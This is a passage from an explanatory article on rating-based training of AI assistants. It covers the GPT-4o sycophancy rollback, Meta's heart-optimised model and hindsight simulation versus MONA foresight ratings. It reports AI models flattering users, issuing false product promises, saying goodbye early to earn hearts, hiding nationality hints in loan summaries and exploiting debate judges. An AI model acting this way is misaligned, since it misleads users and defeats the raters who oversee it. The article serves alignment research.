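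The study's main limitation is that it had no human users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, and they describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic. Their results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many people would give it. The strongest later evidence about real users comes from companies that run chat assistants.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

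OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company worried about the effects on users' mental health, emotional reliance on ChatGPT and risky behaviour. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

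The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

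For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.12 towards flattery. Any two of the changes leave the honest reply ahead by 0.06, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.06.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people would likely do well on them.

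Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. After two days of monitoring early use, including user feedback, it concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and, starting on Monday, restored the previous version over about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and will let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B results look good.

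In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests a preference for agreement that looks good in a single reply but less good over weeks. Some users may also have lacked facts that would have changed their minds, such as the weakness of a plan the model had praised. OpenAI did not report a test that removed only the thumbs data, so we can't tell from its account how much that data contributed or how much of the effect came from errors in predicting ratings.

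### Meta trains a model to earn hearts

Meta's experiment shows more clearly what happens when a developer gives more weight to users' reactions. Users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They then used it, along with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

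The researchers compared three versions of the model in a live test, each on at least a million prompts from real users. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on expert judgments.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
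|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Replies contained more exclamation marks but didn't get longer, and the two versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

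The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye before users had finished the conversation. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. When somebody typed gibberish several times in a row, the model said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and say it limits how far they can optimise for hearts.

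The extra goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Per million replies, the most heavily trained version produced about 20,800 more replies containing "bye" than the baseline. Even if users liked the unnecessary goodbyes as much as the baseline's, each would raise the chance of a heart from about 0.1% to 0.2%, adding about 21 hearts in total. Hearts rose by about 280, and the change in tone is the most likely cause of the rest.

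The pointless goodbyes and the cheerful tone seem to have different causes. The goodbyes come mainly from an error in the reward model, which learned that goodbyes go with hearts but not that the user has to be leaving. Users did give the cheerful model more hearts, and many would probably stand by those ratings. A friendly tone has no obvious hidden consequences, although users in the live test couldn't compare their reply with a more helpful one they might have received.

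The 28% increase is strong evidence of a real effect on reactions, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Han and colleagues assigned users to the three versions but calculated the statistics as if every prompt were independent. One enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the published one, which only just excludes zero for the 9.7% increase.

### Thumbs-up for conversations that weaken judgment

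A user can also like a conversation that leaves them less able to make their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The paper was also a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year.

The researchers looked for three kinds of influence. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for instance by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It might make a value judgment for the user, such as whether their partner is a bad person, or act for them, such as by writing a break-up message that they send unchanged. Transcripts rarely show what happened afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm, which they call disempowerment potential.

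Anthropic used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, after filtering out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

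The approval result comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

When there were signs that the harm had happened, the share of thumbs-up fell below average for value judgments and actions. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. For distorted beliefs, the share stayed above average, even though these users seemed to have accepted something false and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it.

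These findings are correlations in rated conversations. The sample includes only people who chose to give a rating, and Anthropic thinks it probably contains too many very good and very bad conversations. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so the data can't be used to determine how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. The pattern held across different subjects, which makes it less likely to be explained by people rating chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

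Ratings after users acted were also lower partly because of how the researchers identified those cases. They treated expressed regret as a sign that users had acted against their own values, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. People who acted on Claude's advice and were happy with the result would be harder to detect. The finding therefore shows that some users change their minds, but not how often acting on the advice leads to regret.

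Somebody who regrets sending a message didn't know how it would turn out when they liked the draft. A later rating can include that information, and Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes in the hope of getting ratings that do. Somebody who still believes in a conspiracy lacks the information that would change their rating, even after time has passed. Other users may want somebody else to decide. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer, in which case people might stand by their ratings.

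The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favored disempowering replies, as users had. They took 360 invented prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a belief, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from didn't much change how often it chose a disempowering one. So this reward model didn't show the strong preference that users' thumbs ratings suggested, but it didn't do much to select against disempowering replies either. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the model that classified the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

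### What flattery does to the person who rates it

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by controlling how the AI behaves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared people who discussed an interpersonal conflict with a sycophantic model and people who used a less agreeable one. In two studies, participants who used the sycophantic model rated its quality higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

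In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which they offer as one possible explanation for the effect. They also found that the effect wasn't limited to vulnerable or inexperienced users. Ordinary flattery may therefore work on almost anybody, not only on the susceptible 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues showed a model can single out.

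These results give stronger evidence than the Claude ratings do that sycophancy itself raises approval and changes what people intend to do. They don't show what participants later did about their conflicts, or whether they regretted it. Refusing to make peace also isn't always a mistake, since the other person may have behaved badly.

It is hard to tell whether participants rate the reply highly because they lack information or because they like flattery. Some may think the reply is fair because they never heard the other side, while others may know there is another side and prefer not to hear about it. Researchers could test this by showing participants the other person's account and asking them to rate the same reply again. People gave these ratings directly, so predictor error can't explain them.

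There is less evidence about longer use. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 on the psychological effects of sustained conversations with AI. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to people's well-being or their psychological and social health. These results are another reason not to treat a good rating today as a measure of lasting benefit, though they don't show that flattery harms people over months.

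### When ratings follow quality

Ratings often contain useful information. Among the programs that Wen and colleagues tested, correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with the evaluators' verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Different evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.63 with each other, so correctness predicted an evaluator's verdict fairly well, given how much the evaluators disagreed.

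When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the main problem was the substitute reward, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make a model misleading.

OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, replies that the reward model rated as likely to earn hearts generally scored well for helpfulness too. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. The odds were 8% higher for each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts, 5% higher for the same rise in thumbs-up, and 7% lower for the same rise in thumbs-down. People may come back because an assistant is useful or because it flatters them, so this is better evidence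 of lasting satisfaction than of good advice.

Safety was an exception at Meta. Users rarely give hearts even to appropriate refusals, so the reward model for hearts sometimes marked those refusals down. Han and colleagues left this bias in place and relied on the separate safety reward to counter it. They recommend combining predicted hearts with checks on safety, factual accuracy and helpfulness, because hearts alone mostly capture a positive tone.

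Approval can also become a less reliable sign of correctness during training. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones. Before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 29.6% of wrong programs. At that rate, about 70% of approved programs would be correct. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 47.9% of wrong programs, which would lower the figure to about 59%, even though half of all the programs would still be correct.

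Evidence that ratings matched quality before training is therefore not enough to show that they still match it afterward. Meta's heart predictor had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that ten earlier models received, but Meta hadn't trained any of those models to earn hearts. After training on ratings, a developer has to compare them with real results again, using the new model's answers and evaluators with more time or information than the original raters had.

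## Showing raters the outcome or relying on their foresight

If early ratings reward false promises, developers could ask for the ratings later. A customer who has owned the laptop for three weeks knows whether the battery lasts all day, so falsely promising that it does won't earn the assistant a higher rating. Liang and colleagues based a training method on this idea.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. Under MONA, raters score an action by what they expect it to lead to. Its real consequences must not affect the score, because a score that reflects results also rewards any hidden plan that produces them.

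### Advice, decision, outcome, rating

The method is called RLHS, for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice in order to train a model would be wrong, so a language model simulates what happens next. Each round has four stages:

1. The assistant, which can read the product data, answers a customer's questions.
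2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves without buying.
3. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, works out the result, such as whether the TV really has the 8K resolution the customer needed.
4. A rater who knows both the conversation and the result judges the service.

The rater compares the service at two shops and picks the better one. These choices train the assistant, either directly or through a reward model.

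At the checkout, a customer rates the service by the outcome they expect, and the assistant's words can change that expectation. Those words can't directly change the world model's prediction if developers leave the conversation out of that model's prompt. The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, so it can earn a better rating by steering them towards a purchase that turns out well.

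Suppose buyers of the $600 laptop rate the service 5 if the battery lasts all day and 1 if it doesn't. Buyers who take the honest advice and get the $900 laptop give a 4, because they had hoped to spend less. If ratings are collected at the checkout, the false promise gets a 5, more than the honest advice. But suppose the world model gives the cheap laptop a 40% chance of lasting all day, whatever the buyer is told. The false promise then gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 on average, so training favours the honest advice.

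Liang and colleagues argue that a world model can therefore be inaccurate without giving the assistant a reason to deceive. In this example, the 40% estimate would do no harm even if the true chance were 10%. But if the world model put the chance above 75%, the promise would earn more than 4, and training would favour it. The assistant can't cause such an error, but it can learn to exploit an existing one, just as it can exploit errors in a reward model.

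### Models gave the training ratings, and people tested the result

During the main training, all ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta language model that also played the customer and served as the world model. Liang and colleagues trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each of three jobs: advising shoppers, recommending restaurants and recommending online courses. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter shopping assistant trained with a reward model. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

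| Ratings used in training | Average satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but most of the improvement remained. This supports the claim that hindsight can work without a perfect simulator, at least when the simulator only has to check a product's features.

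Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants on 200 people. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with either the assistant trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) or the one trained with simulated hindsight (RLHS). The researchers told participants which feature they needed. Participants then chose questions, read replies the assistant had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product had that feature, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

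| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People gave both sets of ratings. The researchers calculated true utility with their formula for price and requirements, and measured regret by asking buyers whether they wanted to return the product. At the checkout, participants rated the two assistants about equally, even though one gave much worse advice. Learning a single fact lowered the worse assistant's rating by more than a point.

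This is good evidence that outcomes can correct misleading ratings when somebody can supply the right outcome. But the participants were shopping for imaginary products that had to meet requirements set by the researchers, and they learned the result within minutes. Career or medical advice can't be checked against a product table, and its effects take much longer to appear.

Another study checked whether the 70-billion-parameter model was a reasonable substitute for people. In all ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model picked the same shop as the majority. Ten scenarios are too few to be conclusive, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all ten in about one such test in 20.

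Hindsight can also leave out what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently. In one published conversation, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop has two that qualify, at $770 and $950, but the RLHS assistant says that only the $950 one does. The customer buys it, for a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81. If they later learn only that the racks adjust, they have no reason to give the assistant a lower rating. Similarly, participants in the 200-person study who bought nothing received no new information, so they couldn't discover that the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

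### Outcomes that bring hacking back

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes in their loan task, where an agent summarises an application without mentioning nationality and then decides from the summary. They scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the resulting loan decision. The agent still optimised only one step ahead.

Using a frozen model had removed the agent's reason to cooperate with its own future self, but the agent could still score higher by leaving the frozen model hints about the applicant's nationality. It soon learned to hack this way, conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly.

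Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe. Suppose a reviewer has to score the tests an assistant has written before it writes the program:

1. The reviewer predicts how well they could finish the program themselves using these tests. This is very safe, but the assistant can't learn any approach that the reviewer couldn't carry out.
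2. The reviewer predicts how useful the tests will be if the assistant continues, without seeing what it does next. People can often recognise a good plan they wouldn't have thought of, so this method allows more. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.
3. The reviewer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, in which people bet on the result.
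4. The reviewer finishes the program, in a simulator or for real, and scores the tests by how well it turns out. The assistant can then gain by nudging the reviewer into completing a hack without realising it.
5. The assistant finishes the program in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. If it isn't, the assistant at least gains nothing from hacks that depend on details the simulator leaves out.
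6. The assistant finishes the program for real, and the reviewer works out the approval from the final reward. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning and loses all the benefit of MONA.

The loan experiment used the fourth method, with the frozen model in place of the reviewer. RLHS is similar, except that the customer completes the task by deciding what to buy.

The third method can fail even if nobody runs the plan. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary hints at nationality, expect an accurate decision, and bet on a high score. The reviewer would then see the high forecast and approve the summary without learning about the hint.

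Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, suggested that the danger arises when a rater foresees a plan's high score but not the bad method that produces it. A rater who doesn't foresee the score has no reason to reward the plan, and one who foresees both the score and the method will reject it. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, thought the dangerous case less likely than either of the others, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

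### A predictor of approval that avoided hacking and little else

The safest methods still need predictions, which a learned model might make more cheaply than a person. Heath tried this in the small grid world from the MONA experiments, where an agent can block a camera to push a second box into a hole. He trained two simple classifiers, one to estimate the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval score was the first probability minus the second.

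None of the agents trained on this learned approval hacked, but even the best showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for agents trained on exact approval in the original experiment. Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, and most of his results come from a single run. An agent that usually fails to get one box into the hole has little opportunity to hack by getting two in. The pilot shows that the set-up runs, but not whether learned approval is safe or whether agents trained for longer would learn the task, learn to hack, or both.

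The second classifier also needs examples of hacking to learn from. Heath could supply them because everybody knows the camera trick, but there would be no examples of a hack that nobody has discovered.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The experiments' results are compatible. A false promise to a customer is single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent, and hindsight ratings removed the incentive for it. The loan agent's hints were part of a two-step hack, and the outcome-based score rewarded the first step for what it made possible in the second. Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for a single-step problem, but they think foresight ratings, combined with other ways of catching single-step hacks, will be safer for future superhuman systems.

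The outcome was also a better measure of success in the shop experiment than in the loan task. The shop simulation checked whether the product met the customer's requirement, which was close to what the customer wanted. In the loan task, the researchers deliberately chose an outcome that an agent could improve by doing something forbidden. Hindsight works well when a good result is hard to achieve by bad means, or when the rater can also see how the result was achieved.

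The benefit of hindsight also depends on what information the simulator has. The shop's data contain no battery figure for the $600 laptop, so any figure from a simulator that uses only those data would be a guess. A simulator also can't reveal a suppressed error message if its input is the same clean log that misled the rater, so hindsight doesn't automatically prevent deceptive inflation.

Keeping the simulator independent is easier for some tasks than others. In a shopping task, the simulator can predict how well a TV will work without reading what the assistant said about it. But if the assistant writes a program or a persuasive letter, the simulator has to run the program or read the letter to predict the outcome. The assistant could then learn to write programs that work in the simulator but fail elsewhere.

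When raters judge an action by its outcome, they are more likely to reward a hidden plan in longer tasks. If an agent makes 20 decisions and the rater scores the first by the simulated result of all 20, a hack in any of the other 19 can raise that score. In the RLHS experiments, the customer made one decision and the assistant did nothing afterwards, so the assistant had no later chance to hack the result.

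Harm can also arrive after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues prove that when raters see *N* steps of outcomes, the part of a comparison they miss is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. Suppose each step is a day, daily rewards run from 0 to 1, and raters see 21 days. If γ is 0.9, everything after that can matter by at most 0.98, out of a possible total of 10. For somebody who cares about next year almost as much as this week, γ might be 0.999, and the limit is then 978 out of 1,000. Three weeks of hindsight is plenty for a laptop battery but guarantees almost nothing about a career.

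Living through the outcome may not change a rating either, as with the Claude users who still believed something false after acting on it.

### Critiques

Raters who can't see outcomes need help judging actions. The simplest help is to let the system explain its plan, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation may earn approval for a poor action. A second model that looks for faults gives the rater an independent view.

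In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AI models judged whether stronger models had solved coding and logic problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer. In one condition, the stronger model also argued for its answer. In another, a critic stated whether it agreed with the answer, and the critic and the stronger model argued their positions.

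The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. A score that weights right and wrong answers equally rose by 7 to 16 points, depending on the pairing and the prompt. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the system to produce more like it.

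In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and with a critic present, the judge checked the answers far less often and tended to summarise what the critic said. This explanation of why the pairings differed is tentative because there were only five.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so developers could perhaps save money by skipping the rounds of argument. The experiment tested judgments of finished answers and didn't train models on them. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier findings that critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invent problems.

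### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this on 507 people. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken view of the wider topic.

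After people read a debate, their share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, the share did not change clearly (51.3% to 48.8%). This suggests that people benefit from hearing opposing arguments, and that one persuasive model gives unreliable advice. But people who had read a debate still chose the false statement 42% of the time, and a training signal with that many errors would need a lot of repetition or a better panel of judges. Weighted voting by groups did somewhat better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

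Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they conclude that the benefit extended to this point. Their statistical test doesn't support that conclusion, because a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. In groups of identical AI judges, a minority switched from the right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the right one. A developer who replaces human raters with models therefore can't assume that debate will help the models in the same way.

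There is now some direct evidence for debate as a training method, but training on debates introduces a further risk, because debaters can learn what sways the judge. Carro and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on math problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported the same year that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback.

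Aids for raters may not improve as fast as the systems being rated. According to Elasky and colleagues, larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise. They also cite Engels and colleagues, who compared four kinds of oversight task in 2025, including debate, and found that success rates fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

### Smaller steps and what the rater learns

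A rater can also judge less work at a time. Lindner suggested stopping an agent every hour to ask whether its approach is good, instead of scoring only the final result of a day's work. An eight-hour task would then get eight ratings instead of one. Tricks that take several hours become multi-step hacks, and an agent trained with a one-step horizon has no reason to set them up.

Lindner would choose the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or start something that people couldn't undo. Longer steps give the system more freedom to find good strategies, and critiques or debate might let raters judge those steps accurately. But raters who review small pieces separately can miss faults in how the pieces fit together. Each short section of a program may look harmless even though two of them combine to create a security hole, so somebody still needs to review the whole program.

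These aids could also help a rater understand ideas that look strange at first. Filan pointed out that Lee Sedol studied AlphaGo's move 37 for a long time and didn't dismiss it as a blunder. Some of the unusual openings that Go programs introduced make sense to people only after they have followed them for about ten moves. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its rater. Go would make this easy to measure, since the final score clearly shows who won.

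An aid can also give the rater the wrong kind of information. For foresight ratings, an explanation of how an action will work matters more than a forecast of its success. If a critic predicts only that a loan summary will lead to more accurate decisions, the rater has a forecast but no explanation, which is Filan's dangerous middle position. The rater can reject the summary if the critic points out that it hints at nationality.

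### Choosing a rating method

A rating based on real outcomes comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, so whether people can repair the damage matters as much as why the rater can't see it. Simulated outcomes can warn people before an irreversible action, as long as they don't treat a good simulated outcome as permission to proceed.

The table is for cases where each rating covers one decision. For a plan with several steps, foresight ratings with a one-step horizon are safer in every row unless the rater can check how the system reached its result.

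| Why the rater can't judge the consequences | If people can reverse the harm | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| They come late | Hindsight, using real outcomes if they arrive soon enough and simulated ones otherwise | Foresight before the action, with simulated outcomes only as a warning |
| They are hidden | Either method, once the rater has the full record | Foresight before the action, with the complete proposal open to inspection |
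| They are incomprehensible | Hindsight if the result is easy to check and hard to fake, otherwise foresight with critiques or debate | Foresight with critiques, debate and smaller steps, and no approval for anything still unexplained |
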